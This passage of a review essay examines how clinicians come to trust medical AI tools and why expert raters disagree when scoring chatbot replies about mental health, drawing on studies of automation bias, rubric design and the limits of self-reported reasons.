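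Scoring a system's outputs cannot determine whether it meets clinicians' criteria about responsibility. For example, two hospitals could use the same chatbot and get identical answers. At the first, a doctor reviews every answer before the patient sees it, and the hospital accepts liability for mistakes. At the second, answers go straight to patients, and the contract makes individual doctors liable for advice they have never read. The answers would score the same at both hospitals, but a doctor could reasonably accept the chatbot at the first and refuse it at the second.

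Scores still matter to these decisions. A hospital might review every answer from a chatbot that makes a dangerous mistake once in 50 answers, but only a sample if the rate is one in 100,000. Researchers can also test whether review works by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. This tests the reviewers and their working conditions, but lawmakers, insurers and hospitals still have to decide who should pay when a reviewer misses an error.

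Endorsement by colleagues substitutes for evidence that the clinician has not seen herself. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* reports interviews with 11 health professionals and 20 patients about a tool for ruling out heart disease. Ten of the professionals made validity a condition of trust, and five wanted to know that colleagues trusted and used the tool. Eight of the patients would trust it if their doctor did, and three said that it could help them trust their doctor's diagnosis. Relying on other people's trust saves time and is often reasonable, but someone must have examined the evidence. Rai and colleagues suggest that hospital review boards could do this, since few clinicians have the time or training.

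### When ratings and decisions come apart

In an early study of treatment advice, ratings rose with little visible effect on decisions. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to treat four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The cases came from real hospital records. For three of the four patients, the clinicians saw an AI model's recommendations about intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The recommendations appeared either as text alone or with one of two explanatory charts.

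In a study by Sivaraman and colleagues, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when a chart showed which measurements had influenced it than when they saw text alone. They also said the chart increased their confidence more. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with every display, compared with 33% when they had not seen its recommendation. Each percentage came from only 24 decisions, so the difference is about two decisions, and the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the charts. The researchers had also deliberately chosen cases in which the AI disagreed with common practice.

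The think-aloud transcripts showed behavior that a count of matching decisions would miss. Seven clinicians ignored the AI, three either followed it fully or overrode it, and two relied on some part of it every time. The other 12 "negotiated", often by accepting one part of a recommendation and changing or delaying the rest. One did not object to the AI's vasopressor dose but would have started with fluids and added the drug a couple of hours later if the fluids did not work. Usefulness ratings differed with behavior, averaging 4.6 out of 7 among the negotiators and 2.8 among the others.

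Later experiments measured trust and reliance more directly. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which tested AI-supported fact-checking and did not study clinicians, found a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in the AI and their tendency to follow its advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. Participants who trusted the AI more also used the underlying evidence less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." If clinicians behave similarly, some who ask for sources as a condition of trust may stop reading them once they trust the system.

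Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice. Dermatologists who were generally inclined to trust technology trusted the system more and, partly for that reason, relied on it more, but the effect was small. Dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and kept their first answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where it was right and the AI was wrong. The AI improved average accuracy by one percentage point.

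The corresponding figures in the study by Chanda and colleagues, whose participants also worked in dermatology, were 64.3% and 64.6%. Those physicians were much more willing to change their minds, for better and for worse. They were answering written multiple-choice questions and could read the AI's sources. The two studies differ in too many ways to show what caused the gap, but they show why a question such as "Would you rely on AI?" is too general to predict what a dermatologist will do with a particular tool.

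Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, compared trust and acceptance for each piece of advice. They recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel whose members reported their own professions. Each participant read 21 invented cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated their trust, its transparency and how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether the AI had been right only after giving these ratings.

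Participants rated wrong recommendations an average of 0.77 points lower than correct ones across the three seven-point ratings, after adjustment for other factors, so they had noticed some difference. They still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%), and they rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). Overall, they made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with the 52% they would have achieved by rejecting everything.

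The mismatch is striking because one of the three ratings was itself about the likelihood of acting on the advice. A nurse who gives one recommendation a 5 and another a 4 has expressed less trust in the second, but she may still accept both. An average difference in trust protects patients only if it is large enough to change decisions. (Choudhury and colleagues also counted 50 missing decisions as rejections, so the true acceptance rates may have been slightly higher.)

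### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group's recommendations had no errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

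According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The group with flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group averaged 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. Both averages include three cases for which both groups had good advice. If the groups scored similarly on those cases, the gap on the other three was about twice as large.

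The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect a lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. It does show that neither training nor the freedom to ignore the AI was enough to protect these physicians, though a hospital might cite both as reasons to trust its arrangements.

Experience with a system can mislead clinicians too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Three of the 11 professionals in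 the heart disease study said good personal experience with a tool would help them trust it, but a short run of correct suggestions is weak evidence that the next one will be correct.

Explanations may not protect clinicians from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

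These experiments used far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate, which makes wrong advice easier to study but exaggerates how often harm would occur. By contrast, in a trial of AI-assisted pathology reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. The researchers classified 12 observations as harm, meaning that a pathologist became less accurate by adopting a wrong prediction. A tool that sometimes misleads its users can still do more good than harm if it is seldom wrong, but interviews about trust can't establish how often it is wrong.

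### Ranking answers is not relying on them

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) claim to measure "cognitive" and "behavioral" trust. Three physicians assessed AI answers to 315 cases that included medical images. The researchers collected the answers in June 2025 from OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o.

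For cognitive trust, the physicians compared the reasoning of the two versions of o3 and preferred the version with tools in 265 cases (84%). Their notes and the model's records suggested these main reasons: it cited literature or guidelines (119 cases), pointed to the relevant part of an image (69), corrected itself (66), or used a clinical calculator (11). Physicians most often rejected its reasoning because it went around in circles. These findings support the interview evidence that clinicians value a visible process.

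For behavioral trust, the physicians ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The version with tools came first in 154 cases, the version without tools in 101 and GPT-4o in 60. But the ranking records intention rather than behavior, since the physicians did not treat anyone and the study did not record whether they changed a decision of their own. One consideration was whether an answer they disagreed with would persuade them to revise their initial judgment. The researchers could have measured this by asking for a diagnosis before and after the physician saw the answer, as Chanda and colleagues did.

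Ranking also required physicians to put one answer first, even if they would have rejected all three. The first places add up to 315, one for each case. Yan and colleagues count ranking a wrong answer first as over-reliance. By this measure, physicians over-relied on the version with tools in 49 cases, or 23.9% of those in which it was wrong. In some of these cases, every answer may have been wrong and the physician may have picked the least bad one.

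The paper's measure of AI aversion has the reverse problem, because it counts any correct answer that was not ranked first. If two systems gave the same correct diagnosis, one had to rank below the other and be counted as a case of aversion. This may explain much of the difference between the two versions of o3, whose aversion rates were 4.6% with tools and 52.9% without.

The answer format is another reason not to treat the rankings as a measure of reliance. The researchers told each system to name up to five answers, and an AI judge marked the output correct if it contained the right one. A physician can rank one system's list of five diagnoses first without having decided which diagnosis to act on. The study is good evidence of which outputs three physicians preferred, but "intention to adopt" is a more accurate name than "reliance" for what the ranking measured.

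A stronger test would have clinicians make an initial decision, see the system's advice, and then make a final decision. Some of the advice would be wrong, and clinicians could reject all of it. This would still not fully show how clinicians rely on a system in practice, where a mistake can hurt someone and a busy clinician may not read the whole answer. Observing orders and prescriptions in a hospital would come closer.

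### Do trust criteria describe clinicians or systems?

A skeptic could object that trust criteria only show what persuades clinicians. If cardiologists want an endorsement from a colleague, a developer learns how to persuade them, but not whether the predictions are right. The Danish psychologists came to view a model more favorably without seeing evidence of its validity, and the charts in the sepsis study made the AI seem more useful without a clear effect on decisions. A company could even use the criteria as a marketing guide, adding citations and endorsements without fixing the system's errors.

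Meeting clinicians' criteria does not make a system trustworthy, but the criteria can help researchers identify evidence that nobody has collected. For example, the Danish psychologists correctly objected that the model could not read applicants' own words. Researchers could find past applicants whose written comments had changed a psychologist's decision and count how many the model would have handled wrongly. The model's overall accuracy of 0.79 does not show how many of its errors have this cause.

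Even clinicians' wish for a tool that agrees with them can lead to a useful test. Researchers learn little about which is better from cases where the tool and the clinician agree, so they should look at cases where the two disagreed and a later scan, laboratory result or outcome showed which was right. How often the tool was right in those cases shows whether clinicians have reason to listen to it when it contradicts them or are justified in their suspicion.

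Interviewers can ask clinicians what result would make them stop using the system. A clinician who says she needs "transparency" might give a testable criterion, such as stopping if two of the first 20 citations she checked did not support the advice. If she can't think of any result that would make her stop, "transparency" probably describes what makes her comfortable, and researchers should report it as that.

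## When clinicians disagree: error or different standards

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has been drinking more and his hangovers are lasting longer. The chatbot replies warmly, offers some ways to cut down and suggests seeing a doctor, but never mentions that it is an AI. One psychiatrist gives the reply 4 out of 5 for keeping within its limits, and another gives it 2. Averaging in more scores will reduce the effect of the 2 if it is a mistake, but if the psychiatrist chose it because of a considered view of what a chatbot should do for its users, the average will hide that view from the people who build the chatbot.

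### Slips, readings of the rubric and views of care

A slip is a score the clinician would not give again. She may have overlooked the reply's advice to see a doctor, or been torn between 2 and 3 and chosen 2.

Clinicians may also read the rubric differently. One may take "keeping within its limits" to mean admitting to being an AI, while another takes it to mean sending the user to a professional. Or they may agree on what the reply contains and what the rubric means, but hold different views of good care. One may think a chatbot fails a vulnerable person if it doesn't say it's an AI, while another thinks the reminder adds nothing.

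*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical framework for human labeling, separates what raters believe from how consistently they express it. In simplified form:

rater's view = view shared by all raters + this rater's departure from it

score = rater's view + error

Clinicians may rate an answer differently because one of them made an error, such as a slip, or because they have different standards. Different standards can come from interpreting the rubric differently or from disagreeing about what good care is. If each rater scores each answer only once, researchers cannot tell an error from a difference in standards. Having raters score the answers again helps, because errors tend to change between rounds and differences in standards should not. Researchers need another step, such as rewording the rubric, to tell whether clinicians disagree about the rubric or about care.

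| Source of disagreement | If the same raters score again | If researchers clarify the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Scores often change | Little effect |
| Different readings of the rubric | Scores mostly repeat | The gap narrows |
| Different views of good care | Scores mostly repeat | The gap remains, unless the rubric dictates one view |

Explanations are another source of evidence. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a paper on how people label the links between sentences, describes a method in which annotators explain their labels in an extra round and researchers use the explanations to separate misreadings from legitimate differences.

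Even specialists can be inconsistent. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists interpreted the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured how much psychiatrists agreed about AI replies and then asked them how they had judged the replies. The researchers wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and eating disorders, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts, giving 360 replies.

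Three psychiatrists trained in the United States attended a 90-minute calibration session, where they went through the rubric, scored practice replies and discussed their differences. Each then scored all 360 replies alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them. Afterward, each gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

| Factor | A's average | B's average | C's average | ICC, one rater |
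|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
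| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |

Every factor had an ICC below 0.40, which Jafari and colleagues regard as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the reliability to 0.556 at best. Agreement was worst on boundaries, which measures how clearly a reply communicates the AI's limits and advises professional help when the user needs it. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2 on this factor, while A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5.

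In the interviews, the researchers found that each psychiatrist had a different outlook. Psychiatrist A put safety first and said, "my first question is always: could this hurt someone?" Psychiatrist B cared most about whether a reply would lead the user to seek help, and worried about replies "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Psychiatrist C emphasized culture and context, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another.

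The interviews also revealed two standards for boundaries. C gave high scores only when the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few replies did this. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

### The case that the disagreement is principled

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different principles. They argue that the psychiatrists understood the task, since they had similar training and had practiced with the rubric. Their scores also differed in consistent directions, which random mistakes would not produce. In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach that accounted for the scores. All three approaches are defensible, so averaging the scores produces an "arithmetic compromise" that matches no psychiatrist's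 judgment.

The best-supported premise is that the disagreement runs in a consistent direction. A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%, and a rater does not give the same score to 92% of replies by accident. But different readings of the rubric would also produce consistent gaps, so the consistency does not show that the clinicians differ in principle.

The calibration session doesn't rule out different readings either. The rubric has 40 descriptions, five levels for each of eight factors, so 90 minutes allowed a little over two minutes per description if none of the time went to practice. Jafari and colleagues do not report how well the psychiatrists agreed by the end. C's rule about explicit reminders affected nearly every reply, and discussing a few boundary scores should have exposed it. Either the psychiatrists didn't notice the difference during the session,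 or they noticed it and left it unresolved.

For the other factors, slips remain possible because nobody scored any reply twice, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge. A and B gave the same score in 38% of comparisons, and A and C in 33%. If the psychiatrists would have matched their earlier scores only about half the time on a second scoring, as the pathologists did with atypia, their own inconsistency could explain much of the disagreement.

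The interviews are weaker evidence than they seem, because Jafari and colleagues already knew the score patterns and read the transcripts looking for explanations. Their interview guide asked about trade-offs between safety and empowerment, and their coding framework included "safety-first vs. empowerment-focused", so some of the language describing the psychiatrists' outlooks may have come from the researchers. A's safety-first outlook could also explain either high or low scores. The researchers suggest that a safety-first psychiatrist gives high scores because replies that avoid harm generally pass, but if A had given low scores, they could have said that such a psychiatrist is hard to satisfy. A better test would be to give the transcripts to someone who has not seen the scores and ask which psychiatrist gave the lowest scores on each factor.

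### Was C really the strictest?

Jafari and colleagues say C saw the replies as more harmful and less therapeutic than the others did. That reading depends on whether a high harm score means more harm or less, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The methods section gives 5 as the best score on every factor, but the results section treats higher harm scores as meaning more harm.

In the appendix's rubric, a 5 for severity means "No foreseeable harm", and a 5 for likelihood means that the reply contains nothing harmful or clearly discourages harmful action. C gave the replies the highest averages of the three, 4.73 and 4.78, so C considered them the safest.

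C was therefore strict about boundaries and empathy but lenient about harm. Without the boundaries factor, C's average is 3.85, slightly above B's 3.79. This weakens the claim that one outlook explains all of C's scores, though it does not make C's standard for boundaries less sincere. C argued that a chatbot cannot know how isolated users are or whom they can consult, and that this affects the risk. A psychiatrist who applied that concern throughout would probably have given lower scores for likelihood of harm.

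### What the low ICCs leave open

A rater whose scores hardly vary lowers the ICC however well the others agree. Suppose C had given every reply a 2 for boundaries and B had matched A's score every time. A's published average and number of 4s are enough to work out A's other scores, and the ICC(2,1) would then be only about 0.12. The actual figure of 0.087 therefore mostly reflects C's different use of the scale and is very little evidence of whether A and B agreed.

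Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, meaning agreement was worse than chance. A constant gap between two raters is enough to make alpha negative, but Jafari and colleagues take it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. They point out that C scored 2 on 96% of the replies that A had scored 4. C also scored 2 on 92% of all replies, so A's score made little difference to C's.

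Most averages on the harm factors were above 4, so the ICCs may be low partly because the replies differed little, as with the later notes in the study by Shah and colleagues.

Jafari and colleagues also report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous topics, above all suicide. Scores for replies about suicidal thoughts differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. A statistical test suggests that this gap is not due to chance. But in their table, replies about hallucinations averaged slightly higher, at 0.602, and those about distorted body image in eating disorders, which can also be fatal, were near the bottom at 0.469. The highest and lowest topics differ by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Psychiatrists disagreed more about severe cases (0.552) than mild ones (0.512), but they disagreed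 least about moderate cases (0.497).

### Evidence from a larger panel

Jafari and colleagues had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so they cannot separate the outlook from the person. C may have wanted explicit reminders for reasons unrelated to culture. They would need several psychiatrists with each outlook to show that people who share an outlook agree more with one another than with the rest.

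Borgohain and Mariathas studied a far larger group of raters, 186 physicians who made 60,896 judgments for HealthBench, a large collection of medical conversations with AI. The physicians judged whether each answer met a criterion, yes or no, and disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Consistent differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

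Differences in strictness between physicians were therefore a minor problem in HealthBench. Different outlooks could still matter, because two physicians may be equally strict overall but object to different things. The large remainder includes both these differences and slips, and Borgohain and Mariathas cannot separate them because no physician judged the same case twice.

They did find one source of disagreement that researchers can reduce: missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of these cases, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Psychiatrist B described how missing context could cause disagreement: "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two clinicians who picture different patients may have the same view of good care, and a sentence about the patient's age and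 circumstances could bring their scores together. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Splitting the boundaries item

The rubric for boundaries can be read in two ways. A 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans." A 4 means "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted." The reply to the man who is drinking more does not fully match either description. It has no disclaimer, which suggests a 2, but it recommends a doctor and does not diagnose anything, which suggests a 4. C's standard follows the first part of each description, and A's follows the second.

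A revised rubric could ask two yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the reply tell the user that it is an AI and not a professional?
2. Does the reply recommend professional care?

A and C would presumably give the same answers for this reply, "no" and "yes". Whether a reply oversteps into diagnosis would need its own question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work by Mallinar and colleagues in which splitting rating scales into yes-or-no criteria significantly improved agreement between raters. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that yes-or-no checklists raised average agreement among twelve AI judges by 0.45, but advises researchers to correct such figures for chance.

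Researchers could test this idea without recruiting anyone, because Jafari and colleagues have published the replies and scores. They could record which of the 360 replies contain an AI reminder and which recommend care, then check whether C's scores follow the reminders and A's scores follow the recommendations. C gave 28 replies a score other than 2. Those scores averaged about 3.6, which fits C's account that a few replies met the standard, but the account is wrong if those replies contain no reminders.

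Two yes-or-no questions would not settle whether a missing reminder is a fault, or how serious it is. C thinks a chatbot needs to state its limits because it knows so little about the user. B might worry that a stock disclaimer would make the reply colder. The psychiatrists could also disagree about when a user needs professional care, especially in mild cases.

Some of this remaining disagreement is about facts. A trial could randomly include or omit the reminder and count how many users continue the conversation and how many contact a professional. If reminders drove people away without increasing contact with professionals, C might adopt a different standard. If C still wanted reminders because users have a right to know what they are talking to, the dispute would clearly be about values.

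### Averaging scores or keeping them apart

Averaging the psychiatrists' scores can produce a standard that nobody holds. If A gives the reply about drinking a 4 and C gives it a 2, the average is 3. On the rubric, a 3 means a reply with a partial disclaimer that is "mildly over-directive", which is not how either psychiatrist judged it.

How much this matters depends on how researchers use the average. If they only want to rank models on boundaries, C's scores hardly matter, because C takes nearly the same amount off every reply and so A's and B's scores mostly determine the order. C's scores matter more if replies have to reach a pass mark. A reply with scores of 4, 4 and 2 averages 3.33, so it passes if the mark is 3 and fails if it is 3.5. Whoever sets the mark is therefore deciding, perhaps without realizing it, whether chatbots must identify themselves.

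A standard can be reasonable even if nobody holds it. Members of a hospital committee may all accept a policy that none of them would have chosen alone, and they know what they are giving up and can defend the result. But nobody in Jafari and colleagues' study negotiated the average or agreed to it.

A majority vote has a different drawback, since C would usually be outvoted. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) cites work by Gordon and colleagues showing that combined labels can make it hard to tell a model's errors from disagreement among people. If an AI judge agreed with C that the reply about drinking was inadequate, a majority vote would count the judge as wrong.

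Researchers who study labeling increasingly recommend keeping each rater's judgment. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes this "perspectivist" approach as meant to apply beyond the most subjective tasks. The review also cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that disagreement about what a sentence implies persisted as they collected more ratings, so noise alone could not explain it. But keeping every judgment also preserves slips and misreadings alongside serious objections. A developer should not accommodate a clinician's disagreement if it arose because the clinician missed the sentence about seeing a doctor.

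*TherapyGym* (2026), which presents a system for evaluating and training therapy chatbots, instead dropped two dimensions on which agreement or correlation between raters was 0.35 or less. This makes the remaining scores more dependable, but it can remove an important subject from the evaluation. Applying the same cutoff to Jafari and colleagues' single-rater ICCs would have removed all their factors.

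A more selective policy would treat each source of disagreement differently. Averaging is reasonable for slips. When raters have read the rubric differently, researchers can fix the wording and have the raters score again. When raters hold different views of care, researchers can report the scores separately and leave the choice to someone accountable for it, such as the clinical director of a crisis line. Jafari and colleagues also suggest using strong disagreement as a warning, so that a deployed system behaves more cautiously or sends the case to a person. For their data, this would mean extra care with replies about suicide, self-harm and psychosis.

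### Declaring outlooks or calibrating longer

Jafari and colleagues oppose adjudication, in which raters or a senior expert settle on one score, for three reasons. Longer discussion might make the psychiatrists conform to the group, and their scores would then no longer be independent. The psychiatrists disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, and adjudication would force somebody to abandon theirs. Adjudication also assumes that there is a correct score to find, but as B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response."

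They recommend that raters instead declare their clinical framework before scoring. Each score would be labeled with that framework, so developers could see, for example, that safety-first clinicians accept a reply that culturally oriented ones reject. Developers of a service with a known purpose could give more weight to raters whose approach suits it. This would be hard for a general-purpose chatbot, because its developers can't know whether the next user will be in crisis.

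Clinicians' stated theoretical orientations might not reveal the differences that affect their ratings. In the study, psychiatrists A and B both described their orientation as "biopsychosocial", meaning that they consider biological, psychological and social causes, and C gave the same term along with "cultural". Yet A gave a higher score than B in 46% of comparisons and a lower score in 16%. Clinicians may also fail to apply the orientation they state, since people have limited insight into their own judgments. Researchers could learn more by asking specific questions, such as "Should a chatbot lose marks if it never says it is an AI?", and comparing the answers with the scores clinicians then give.

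The objections to adjudication are also weaker when clinicians disagree about a fact, such as whether a reply mentions being an AI, than when they disagree about empathy, which may have no correct score. Raters can settle a factual question through discussion without anyone giving up their philosophy. To limit conformity, they could score privately, discuss their reasons, and then score privately again. Researchers would keep both sets of scores and ask anyone who changed a score whether they had noticed something new or merely deferred to the others.

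Psychiatric researchers often calibrate raters for much longer than 90 minutes. Before clinicians rated patients for *ADAPTS* (2026), a system for tracking psychiatric symptoms, they trained on the Hamilton scales, standard measures of symptoms such as depression, until they reached an ICC of at least 0.8. They then had weekly checks to prevent drift in their standards. Rating symptoms on an established scale is probably easier to standardize than judging what a chatbot should have said, but a single session is still a weak test of what calibration can achieve.

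### Panels that agreed better

Recent panels judging AI replies about mental health have reached very different levels of agreement. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbots' behavior was, and their ratings had an ICC(2,1) of 0.31. This is close to the best result in Jafari and colleagues' study, so the disagreement among that study's three psychiatrists was not unusual.

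*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) worked with clinicians on 22 criteria for how chatbots should treat teenagers and revised them over 11 rounds of review. Ten clinicians then scored 30 simulated conversations in two calibration rounds, with three clinicians for each conversation. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.55, which is better but still moderate after so much preparation. Most of the 658 sets of ratings concerned criteria that did not apply to the conversation, so the figure largely reflects agreement about whether a criterion applied.

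OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. These percentages include agreement by chance. If half the replies were undesirable, raters guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance would be about 0.42 to 0.54.

The highest agreement figure, 96%, comes from Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026), in *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*. Three clinicians rated 267 replies on seven dimensions, but the researchers calculated agreement after reducing the five-point scores to adequate or inadequate, so a 3 and a 5 may count as agreement. High agreement is also easy to reach if nearly all replies are adequate, because two clinicians who each call 95% of replies adequate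 at random will agree about 90% of the time.

| Panel | What raters decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Scores from 1 to 5 on eight factors | ICC 0.087–0.295 |
| *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* | How concerning the chatbot's behavior was | ICC 0.31 |
| Mock and colleagues | Whether each of 22 criteria applied, and whether the chatbot met it | Alpha 0.55 |
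| OpenAI | Desirable or undesirable | 71–77%, uncorrected |
| Bentley and colleagues | One of four categories on five dimensions | Alpha 0.77 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Adequate or inadequate, after merging scores | 96%, uncorrected |

The strongest evidence for more calibration comes from VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test on which Bentley and colleagues' clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77 after training and feedback. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that in an earlier phase, clinicians chose matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the dimension. The developers then reduced the response options from five to four. Percent agreement and alpha are different measures, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rubric and how much from training.

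The later VERA-MH rubric also resolves much of the dispute between A and C. It scores referral to human care separately from AI boundaries, and classifies a failure to mention being an AI as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". Someone with C's views could apply that rule accurately while thinking it too lenient. High agreement on such a rubric shows that clinicians can apply the same standard, but they may still disagree about whether it is right. Researchers could check by asking after each score, "Would you have given this rating if the rubric had left it to you?"

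## Whether clinicians can say how they judged

Clinicians interviewed after scoring may reconstruct their reasons instead of remembering them. A physician may say she gave an answer a 2 because its warning came late, when in fact she scored it harshly because the previous answer was excellent. Researchers therefore need evidence beyond the interview to tell whether the reasons she gives affected the score.

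### The case against self-reports

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible cause and report that, which can feel just like remembering.

In one experiment, 52 passersby chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

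People also explain their judgments by citing factors that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting the description changed the average rating of the scene's emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, yet 86% of the students who had read it said it increased the impact. A clinician could similarly attribute a low score to a missing citation that didn't affect the score.

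In a third experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Most of those who saw the cold version found all three irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings and said that these traits had made them like him less. This is a halo effect, in which an overall impression changes judgments of particular qualities. A physician who likes an AI answer may likewise give it a high rubric score for clarity, then sincerely name clarity as her reason for liking it.

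Nisbett and Wilson's strongest evidence is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a job application in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced them. Other people, who had not read the application, guessed how such facts would influence their own judgments.

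| Quality rated | Correlation between the women's reports and the facts' actual effects |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 |
| Likability | −0.31 |

The reports about intelligence were very accurate, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). The reports closely resembled the guesses for all four qualities. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on common beliefs, such as the idea that good grades make a person seem intelligent. They proposed a demanding test of whether a person has shown insight into her judgment, which she passes only if her account is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

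These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each compares average reports with average effects for only five facts. With five pairs of numbers, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the three low values are compatible with a fair amount of insight. Averages can also hide individual insight. If one woman liked the applicant more for spilling her coffee, and knew it, the average would not show this when most of the group felt otherwise.

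Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that their own data do not hold up once one accounts for participants' responses to cues about what the experimenters expected.

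Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the reasons for their judgments accurately when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. They thought clinicians might do fairly well because their training includes explicit rules about what should affect a diagnosis. They expected people to overlook the influence of item order, contrast with the previous item, and things that did not happen. The first two could easily affect someone scoring 264 chatbot answers in a row. A missing warning is an example of the third, but physicians in the diabetes study did mention missing warnings, perhaps because their training had taught them which ones to expect.

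### When people can report their thoughts

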